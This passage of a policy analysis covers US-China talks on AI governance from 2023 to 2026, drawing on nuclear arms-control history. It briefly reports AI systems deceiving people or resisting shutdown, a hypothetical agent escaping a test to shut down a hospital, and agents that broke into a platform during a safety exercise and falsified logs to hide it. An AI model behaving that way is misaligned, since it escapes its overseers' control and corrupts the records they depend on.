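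Beijing's own technical documents describe much the same danger as Amodei does. On the day of Guo's first answer, Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI safety framework. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the framework as saying that AI shows a trend toward "recursive self-improvement" and might move too fast for humans to control. The framework also discusses models that deceive people or resist being shut down. But its measures are recommendations, so it is weak evidence that China would slow its own companies.

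The ministry's tone warmed after Xi and Trump agreed on an AI dialogue later that month. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September Guo described the dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said the two countries should jointly discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not say what the rules should limit. China would have less reason to complain about rules it had helped write than it had about the 1963 test ban.

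### Slowing down as containment

The state-run newspaper Global Times was much blunter than the ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) gives the reasoning. The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's progress first, so that the American lead would grow, and only then to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. It listed three measures:

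- a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery
- action against distillation
- tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

The editorial correctly described the measures and the wider lead that Amodei wanted before the hardest negotiations. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked for a crackdown on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

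The editorial's claim about Amodei's motive is weaker. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, Global Times said his true agenda was to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". But Amodei also wanted limits on American companies, including his own, which a plan meant only to contain China would not need. He could both sincerely fear AI and want China to stay behind.

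The 1963 test ban is again the closest nuclear parallel. Kennedy wanted it mainly to stop a Chinese bomb but said so only in private, while Amodei published his wish to keep China behind. A bigger difference is that the test ban let its signatories keep testing underground, while a real slowdown would stop American companies from doing work they still badly want to do.

China was already complaining of containment before Amodei's essay. In December 2025, after the United States and six other countries had signed a declaration on supply chains for AI, People's Daily's *China's blueprint for global AI governance* criticized exclusive blocs and "small yards with high fences". In April 2026, the foreign ministry rejected American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion" (China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological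 coercion* (2026)). A few days before Amodei's essay, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's reply that distillation was common practice and that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", "monopoly" being a word Beijing had also used about the test ban and the NPT.

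Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, has encountered this suspicion in person, and told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Lizzi Lee, an analyst quoted by Business Standard, thinks the suspicion is mutual, since each country wants to be sure the other cannot get a chokepoint over its technology. If the United States tightened chip controls now and offered to negotiate later, China would have to accept a chokepoint in return for a promise of talks.

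Global Times added an argument that China did not make about nuclear weapons. It said excluding China would make loss of control over AI more likely everywhere, because it would make it harder to learn by trial and error. Companies that cannot share what they learn may well repeat each other's mistakes, and an AI accident could spread across borders. This is a good argument for sharing safety research but a less persuasive one against chip controls, because a company with fewer chips will probably train less capable models, which are less likely to escape control.

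Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, expressed the same distrust without the official language. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes his blog post, which spread widely in September. Liu feared that a few companies would control the most advanced AI while everyone else had only weak versions. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent this, and wanted advanced AI to be open and cheap.

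Liu also wrote that he could not slow down, because other companies' models would still advance and end his career. This is close to the usual argument for arms control, that each side would prefer to stop but cannot safely stop alone. Liu described this problem clearly but still did not want Anthropic to lead.

### Scientists who share the alarm

Some of China's most prominent AI scientists think AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. On a panel in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, said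 on the same panel that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for strict international limits on advanced AI, selected these statements to show that China would cooperate. They are good evidence that these scientists are worried, but not that their view is typical.

All three scientists belong to the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models at home. They think the government, whose priority at home was economic growth, backed the association mostly to gain a place in international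 discussions.

China's arms control experts were in a similar position in the 1990s, when China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty largely for its international standing. The AI scientists may likewise have more influence when refusing an agreement would embarrass Beijing.

However, the scientists' main argument has no real equivalent in China's nuclear history. A Chinese warhead endangered China only if someone launched it by mistake or provoked a war with it. The scientists fear that an AI system could act against everyone, including the country that built it. If they are right, China has a reason to restrain its own companies whatever the United States does, and should not wait for the stronger power to go first. By mid-2025 the scientists had not turned this argument into domestic safety rules. In particular, Singer and colleagues noted that Chinese frontier models lacked rigorous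 evaluations.

### Rules on use instead of limits

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, accepts part of the nuclear comparison. In October 2019 she and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, began leading Track 2 talks on military AI. Sarah Zheng reports in *China-US relations* that the participants discussed targets AI weapons should never attack, data they should never use, the application of international law, and human oversight. Allen said the two countries did not have to return to Cold War brinkmanship.

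Fu told a forum at Tsinghua University that experts considered the weaponisation of AI inevitable, so governments had to find a suitable way to govern it. She wanted an inclusive international committee to develop norms. Her approach regulates conduct, as some arms control does, but leaves out numerical limits and inspections. It therefore resembles China's no-first-use pledge and is just as hard to verify.

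China's 1964 statement called for abolishing nuclear weapons. Fu instead assumes that nobody can prevent AI weapons, and she does not ask the United States to give up anything first. Her approach has made the talks easier to continue. Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, which is the Chinese host, counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Each side had also published three reports on what it meant by various AI terms.

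In a March 2026 report, Tsinghua CISS discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, a subject on which the two governments might agree more easily. Kissinger and Allison had hoped for this kind of cooperation, though it would give China a role it used to condemn the superpowers for playing. Cooperation would also be awkward for Chinese companies that publish their models, because terrorists can download them too.

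### Zheng Yongnian and the "cold peace"

Zheng Yongnian, a well-known Chinese political scientist, wants AI talks but hopes they will not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation". In a 2024 interview, available in English as Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*, he agreed with Kissinger that AI was the subject on which China and the United States most needed serious talks, and thought it might change the world more than nuclear weapons had. But he pointed out that the Cold War superpowers negotiated only after each could destroy the other, and that they achieved only a cautious "cold peace".

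He gave two reasons why AI should be different. First, nuclear weapons are mostly a deterrent and remote from ordinary life, while people use AI every day, so turning it into a purely strategic tool would be a disaster for both countries. Second, AI spreads easily, and he doubted that either country could completely shut out the other's AI.

Zheng wanted the two countries to learn from each other instead. He compared technology to a car, which needs an engine and brakes. In his view, the United States had the better engine, its large models and algorithms, while China had the better brakes, its regulation. Unfortunately, he said, Washington's priority was to restrict China's AI, which might lead to something like the nuclear arms race.

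Part of this is Beijing's usual argument that political relations come first. The points about AI's place in daily life and how easily it spreads are new. They are good arguments against a general restriction on AI, but Amodei's proposals concern a small number of frontier models before their release. The ease with which AI spreads can also be a reason to act before people have copied a model. A cold peace, however unsatisfying, kept the superpowers from fighting a nuclear war.

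Official commentary has since taken up the more comfortable half of Zheng's argument. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, published after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, cites Kissinger on the need for cooperation without mentioning his nuclear comparison. It describes the two countries' strengths as complementary and gives examples of business partnerships, such as one between the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the American chip company Nvidia. These partnerships depend on American companies being allowed to sell to China, so the article also makes a case against export controls.

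### Entangled systems

Other Chinese experts worry less about AI by itself than about its connections with satellites, computer networks and nuclear weapons. Specialists call this entanglement. An attack meant to cut off troops' communications might also interrupt nuclear command, and the government under attack could mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike.

Jiang (2026), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses satellites, cyberattacks and AI in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. The American satellite network Starlink serves civilians but could quickly support armed forces in a crisis. Jiang says the plan is for 40,000 Starlink satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 satellites in orbit. Cyberattacks on satellites or ground stations could reach nuclear command systems, and it is hard to tell who carried them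 out. AI could help leaders understand a crisis faster, but it could also flood them with information. An enemy might poison its data, or the system might behave in ways its makers did not intend.

Jiang reports that Beijing blames these dangers more on the "unilateralism of specific countries" than on the technologies. This continues China's long-standing emphasis on intentions over capabilities. The new problem is the difficulty of separating civilian from military systems. A missile silo has only one use, whereas Starlink can provide internet access and military communications at the same time, and one businessman can decide who gets the service.

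Most of Jiang's remedies would have been familiar to American and Soviet negotiators. China and the United States would:

- reaffirm that humans will control nuclear weapons
- promise not to attack each other's AI systems for nuclear command
- keep nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles, starting in places such as the Taiwan Strait
- set up new hotlines that would work even if an attack had knocked out power and communications.

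He also wants each of them to help other nuclear states avoid an AI accident, with China talking to Pakistan and the United States to India.

Jiang also connects AI with China's no-first-use policy. He writes that some Chinese experts believe the pledge simplifies nuclear command and relieves time pressure. A government that will use nuclear weapons only after an attack does not have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real, so it has less need for a fast automated system that could be wrong. This is a better argument for the pledge than the one China made in 1964, which mainly presented the pledge as a test of sincerity. But the argument depends on weapons and commanders surviving the attack, because a government that doubts they will survive has a reason to act quickly despite its pledge.

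Jiang admits that his measures fall well short of credible and verifiable assurances. They would also let companies improve frontier models as fast as they liked, which was Amodei's main concern. Still, his list shows that not all Chinese experts reject the Cold War model entirely. He wants its hotlines and strategic stability talks, which Beijing has often been reluctant to use.

### Is there a single race?

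Many American proposals assume that both countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races". By his account, China wants to spread AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy, while the United States focuses on AGI.

If China is pursuing a different goal in AI from the United States, as it claims, then only the United States is doing the most dangerous work, trying to build systems that might improve themselves beyond human control, and it should be the one to stop. China makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons when it tells the two largest nuclear powers to disarm first. But in that case China has a smaller arsenal of the same weapons, whereas in AI it claims to be pursuing something different.

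Some Americans who know China well at least partly believe the claim. Sullivan says Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so they saw warnings about loss of control as rather abstract. The newspaper reports that most insiders think Beijing is sincere when it tells its companies to favour applications.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says many Americans cannot believe that China would ignore something as important as AGI, and wonder whether it has a secret programme to build it. Sheehan himself points to a shortage of money as well as chips. OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion at the time, and leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market about $20 billion. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, says China has fallen behind without meaning to. Some heads of Chinese laboratories have said they lack computing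 power and may never catch up. Remler also says Anthropic's Mythos model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", which suggests that they are interested in the race.

Both explanations are probably partly true. A country short of chips has good reason to concentrate on applications, whether or not its leaders believe in AGI, so China's present spending does not show what it would do with more chips. In an essay in the June report from Tsinghua CISS, the scholar Lu Chuanying compares the Chinese and American paths to AGI, which suggests that at least some Chinese experts think China is on such a path.

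An offer to limit only work toward AGI would help test China's claim that only the United States is racing to build it. A country that did not want AGI would lose little by accepting. If China refused, it could no longer make that claim convincingly, even though its reason might be that it objected to inspection or that AGI research is hard to separate from ordinary improvements its factories could use.

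### Writing for Chinese readers

Much of this material is meant for foreigners. Global Times and People's Daily publish English editions to explain China's position abroad, and a network based in Seoul published Jiang's article in English. Writers addressing foreign readers have reason to stress cooperation and say less about catching up with the United States.

Chinese-language writing on military AI is more anxious. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 academic articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. These writers used the United States as a model and as a measure of China's progress. They overwhelmingly wanted China to adopt AI quickly, more to catch up with the United States than to overtake it. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng of the military's National Defence University, wrote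 in 2016 that China could catch up gradually in older military technology but might never recover if it fell behind in AI, because a war might not leave it enough time.

Hu's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is not in a race, although he was writing about weapons, not AGI. It also gives China a reason to reject any limit that takes effect while it is behind. Chinese weapons experts reasoned similarly about nuclear testing in the 1990s. Hu's fear that a gap could become permanent goes further, since China always expected its small nuclear force to be enough.

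The articles are also limited as evidence, because people who write about military AI tend to favour it and the sample leaves out secret documents and everything after 2022. But a few authors urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI too hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces.

Censorship also affects what people publish in Chinese. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, broke off a sentence about communism in his post because he worried it would not get past the censors. Chinese writers who agree with Amodei may therefore keep quiet, particularly now that state media have called his plan a weapon against China. But support for a slowdown is sometimes allowed. In 2023, Zeng Yi signed a widely publicised open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The letter was addressed to every AI laboratory and did not call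 for an end to chip sales to China.

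## US–China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

China has brought some of its habits from nuclear arms control to the government talks on AI. It has agreed to general pledges and exchanges of views but not to any limit or inspection, and it has kept complaining about export controls. It has departed from those habits in other ways. It seemed to want an emergency channel for AI from the start, it made a pledge about AI while refusing nuclear talks, and it kept talking after new American chip restrictions. The United States let the talks lapse for more than a year and now also opposes limits, so the lack of agreed limits is weak evidence of China's own position.

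### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, roughly as Kissinger and Allison had suggested, but they did not agree on any limits. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a channel for AI emergencies. This is only an impression of what they wanted, but it is surprising because the Chinese government distrusts hotlines.

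The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

China's own account partly confirms this. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' statements after the talks. China called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive" but said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI industry. It also wanted the United Nations to lead global governance of AI. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no joint projects.

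The choice of delegates probably made the conversation harder. The White House and the State Department sent technology specialists, while the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry and other agencies. Brookings calls this a mismatch. Chinese diplomats who handle relations with Washington would raise China's biggest complaint about Washington, and might have had little to say about models escaping control. Accounts differ on the main subject of the meeting, which Brookings describes as military uses of AI.

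A deeper explanation may be that China sees American proposals for limits as "a trap", as Jake Sullivan has said. China had some reason to be suspicious, because the United States was restricting its access to chips while asking to talk about safety. But in Geopolitechs' summaries, neither government's statement mentions an American proposal to limit Chinese AI. If the four attendees are right, Chinese officials were suspicious even of a discussion of risks.

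Americans have a similar suspicion of China. The Los Angeles Times describes a worry in Washington that Beijing will win easier terms by saying it is behind, as many American officials think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

In the Geneva talks, as in nuclear arms control, China treated negotiation as part of the political relationship and used it to contest American policy. This similarity is important, but any country would probably have complained about the chip controls, whatever its nuclear history. In nuclear disarmament, China has usually asked the stronger side to act first, yet it attended the Geneva talks while the chip controls were in force.

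### The Lima statement

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the importance of "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments had reached.

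The agreement's wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. It would allow AI to search satellite images for signs of an attack, or to recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. It does not specify how much that person may rely on the machine.

The pledge resembles a no-first-use pledge. It required no inspections or disclosure, and neither side can verify that the other will keep it. It probably required little change from China, given how China already stores its warheads. China made the pledge four months after suspending nuclear arms talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. It was therefore willing to agree with Washington on a nuclear subject during that dispute, provided the agreement was a statement of intentions.

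Sullivan saw the statement as a start and told the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it showed little interest. According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post responsible for it continued after the change of president. The two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security research centre, finds this remarkable given the pace of AI development (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

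The lapse supports a complaint China has made since the 1990s, that an agreement with one American president may not outlast his presidency. The Lima statement did not commit either government to further talks, so the Trump administration broke no promise by neglecting them. But an official in Beijing who had argued for working with Washington on AI would have had few results to point to.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

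In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos, because it could break into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May, alarm about Mythos in both capitals led officials to discuss reviving the emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

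Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, but their governments were not equally eager to announce the result. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered aircraft, beef and rare earths but did not mention AI. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump had told Fox News only that they had discussed guardrails, which he said were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" about ways to keep advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

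In the nuclear talks of 2023, the United States asked about risks and China preferred other subjects. But on AI, China was the first to confirm a dialogue, while Trump doubted that rivals could agree on restraints.

China also seems to have taken the dangers of AI more seriously than it had in Geneva. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models well enough. This evidence is second-hand, and the concern is convenient for China because it puts the burden on American companies. But such a concern is hard to reconcile with the view that runaway AI is only a theoretical problem.

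In May, the White House accepted one Chinese idea when it called in a fact sheet for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", using "strategic stability" in the broad political sense that Chinese officials prefer. The phrase described the whole relationship, including trade, and did not commit either country to anything on nuclear weapons or AI.

### AI inside the trade talks

The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side. Bill Bishop's proposal had named both men. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of a report on economic consultations. On 24 September China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation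 mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held their first meeting on AI in Geneva.

A few days later, the ministry explained the results of the trade talks under ten headings. AI was the seventh, after coal, farm goods and financial services and before direct flights. The ministry's Chinese text, reprinted by the financial site Wallstreetcn, places the AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, with He and Bessent in charge. It also extends the trade truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

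This arrangement puts the AI talks under senior officials who meet often, unlike the Geneva talks. It also gives both governments more reason to stay in the talks, because a quarrel over AI could disturb tariff cuts they both want. But any trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks, and if the truce collapses, He and Bessent may stop meeting altogether.

The link to trade also makes it harder to keep chips out of the discussion. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a Chinese blogger, reports in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda. If so, China accepted a dialogue that left out the subject it had pressed in Geneva. It could still raise the controls with the same American officials as part of another topic. Lianhe Zaobao reports that on a video call on 6 November, He protested about recent American trade restrictions.

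Wang also suggests that an incident in the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, was a reason for the agreement. He recounts a CNN story of 18 September, which said that an AI chatbot used by American military intelligence had produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

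Wang points out that the talks opened two days after CNN's report and that the governments announced an incident channel within a week. The timing is weak evidence that the report led to these steps. Officials had been exploring a channel since May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cites a Reuters report from before the talks that Bessent would lead them. If CNN's account is accurate, though, the kind of pledge the leaders made in Lima has a gap, because the machine almost led people to board a Chinese ship by force even though they were in charge of the operation throughout.

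### Two texts of one agreement

Trump and Xi approved the results at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. The two governments described them in almost the same words but named the technology differently. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short official bulletin, and from the commerce ministry.

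| | American text | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on SI risks and benefits | Exchange views on AI risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November, or before the end of November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
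| Place in the relationship | Listed among the summit's results | Part of the trade consultations, under He and Bessent |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump objected to the older term because "artificial", he said, makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's bulletin does not mention the agreement and refers only to AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American change of name but kept using its own term.

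The choice of name could affect what the channel covers. Superintelligence technically means AI that far exceeds humans, and a channel for incidents involving such systems might never be used. The White House uses SI for AI in general, so the two texts probably have the same scope. Still, a definition signed by both governments would help officials who have to decide quickly whether to report an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters before the talks that the two sides might begin with basic terms such as "frontier model".

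Neither text commits anyone to test models, slow their development or let inspectors in. Trump clearly did not want such commitments, and his remarks suggest that the leading country can also see limits as a trap. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up", because the country led China by at least a year. He also complained that "they" wanted to stop American progress, without making clear who "they" were.

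On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new arrangement, a narrow warning system between the two countries, was closer to American thinking than to China's. China had been promoting wide-ranging rules for all countries. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

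The journalist had a point. On nuclear weapons, China has preferred to discuss risks multilaterally and has said that preventing crises should come before managing them. On AI, it accepted a bilateral channel for managing crises while the causes it complains about, such as the chip controls, remained. The concession was small, because the channel requires neither country to reveal anything in advance and treats both alike. But it shows that China will accept risk reduction with Washington when the terms are easy enough.

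### What an incident channel would need

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios that some people compared the new channel to the Cold War's red telephone, and that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. A hotline between presidents can work with little preparation because a president generally knows whether he has launched a missile, but governments know much less about what private companies' AI systems are doing.

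The channel between the two governments is only the last part of the process of reporting an AI incident. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. The company first has to discover that its own agent was responsible, then tell the American government. The government has to decide that the incident is worth reporting and find someone in Beijing to tell. That person has to tell whoever is dealing with the hospital before other Chinese officials conclude that the United States has attacked it.

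Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Bessent had described American companies' cooperation with the government in May as entirely voluntary, which would leave Washington dependent on what they chose to disclose. Even an honest company may be slow to discover an incident. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs.

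The governments then need a threshold for which incidents to report through the channel. Wang's article cites a British organisation, CLTR, that counted 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If the channel carried all of these, officials would soon stop reading the messages. The article also cites Stanford University's count of 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025. The counts cover different years, but such a large difference also suggests that people don't agree on what an incident is.

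Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command. Wang reports that the governments disagree over who decides whether a case is serious, and that China wants equal treatment and fears Washington will set the definition alone. This is a long-standing Chinese complaint about American rule-making, and a jointly agreed list of examples would probably resolve most of the disagreement.

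The channel also needs staff, because Bessent and He can lead negotiations but cannot answer messages at all hours. Triolo suggests technical specialists, perhaps in the two countries' AI safety institutes. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If Chinese staff need their superiors' permission to reply, the channel could be as slow as the military hotlines have been.

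Getting the other side to believe the message would be harder. If the United States told China that the attack on the hospital was an accident, Chinese officials would have to consider that a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same. The company's logs could help to prove the claim, but they might also reveal how the model works or where its security is weak. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

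In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing", in which officials first discuss incidents already known to the public and agree on detailed disclosure rules later. This would suit China's preference for deciding what it discloses. It would also let staff on both sides get to know each other before an emergency, though it would not show whether either side would report an incident that the other had not discovered.

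Chinese specialists have made similar suggestions. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua scholar considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and wants narrow projects instead, including joint exercises and channels for incidents. She warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The Chinese argument that hotlines encourage American patrols could apply here too, since a channel that limits the damage from accidents also makes it easier for American companies to keep taking risks. But Chinese companies could also cause accidents abroad, so China has more to gain from this channel than from one that mainly protects American patrols.

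### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, was less specific at the same event. World Journal's *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會* quotes him only as saying that joint efforts by the two countries were indispensable to better AI governance.

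Sharing test methods would go beyond what either government announced in September and come close to what Knight and Singer proposed. But Bessent said only that he expected it, and the Chinese texts do not mention it.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested, but the meeting went ahead. China had also attended the September talks within two weeks of the US accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. In 2024, by contrast, it suspended nuclear talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

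Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do, which could explain the difference. China also had more to lose in 2026, because breaking off the talks would have put the trade truce at risk. The two cases suggest that an AI dialogue can survive a technology dispute, at least while relations are otherwise good, but they do not show that it would survive a large arms sale to Taiwan.

Xi and Trump took different positions on AI on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times (Global Times 2026, citing Xinhua). Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence"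 but does not describe any agreed safety mechanism. Trump also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations. He did not say whether he meant national rules, which could be consistent with his opposition to global ones.

Bessent made a stronger claim the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. But Bessent's wording varied within the interview. At one point he said people had to be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another only in major operations. The first version would rule out an automatic defence that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, while the second might allow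 it.

Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim, but it is much vaguer and does not mention the armed forces. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat it as an American account of a conversation, like Trump's story about a Chinese offer on nuclear cuts. If Beijing confirms it, Beijing will have made another pledge about conduct that neither side can verify. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

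The November session of the dialogue was apparently a different meeting from the one in Shenzhen. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November, within the trade mechanism. UDN did not name its source for the date. Its report came out before the planned session, so it does not establish that the session took place.

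## What China proposes for AI instead

China proposes one set of AI rules for every country, negotiated through the United Nations, instead of a bargain between two powers. The rules would protect each country's right to develop AI and prohibit most American technology restrictions. China has set this out in a governance initiative, an action plan, a white paper and a speech by Xi, and has founded an international organisation to promote it. All of them mention safety but contain almost no enforceable duties.

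### The 2025 white paper

On 27 November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. One of its five chapters covers "emerging fields", meaning space, cyberspace and military AI. Mokry, who compared the paper with those of 1995 and 2005, considers this chapter the most striking change. In 1995 China mostly described its own restraint, whereas it now claims to lead the governance of these fields.

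Much of what China proposes for AI comes from its nuclear policy. It says it will not join an arms race in either AI or nuclear weapons, and that it is modernising its forces only for defence. It wants the UN to lead on AI and developing countries to have more say. China's State Council Information Office wrote that "human beings rather than weapons" should decide wars, which is close to what China said about the bomb in 1964.

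According to the white paper, people must take final responsibility for military AI, keep weapons under human control and follow the laws of war. The paper does not limit any system, propose inspections or set dates.

China asks for much more in other fields. It wants a legally binding treaty against weapons in space, for which it and Russia submitted a draft in 2008 and a revision in 2014. It also wants a binding addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, with verification. Both would constrain the United States, which is planning interceptors in space and rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001. (Washington objects that the space draft has no means of verification and leaves out weapons launched from the ground.)

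China is more cautious about a treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, which could limit its own build-up. It supports such a treaty in principle and says it should be verifiable. But it insists that all the key countries take part and that negotiations happen only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has been deadlocked for decades. China therefore seems more willing to demand binding rules when they would mainly restrict the United States.

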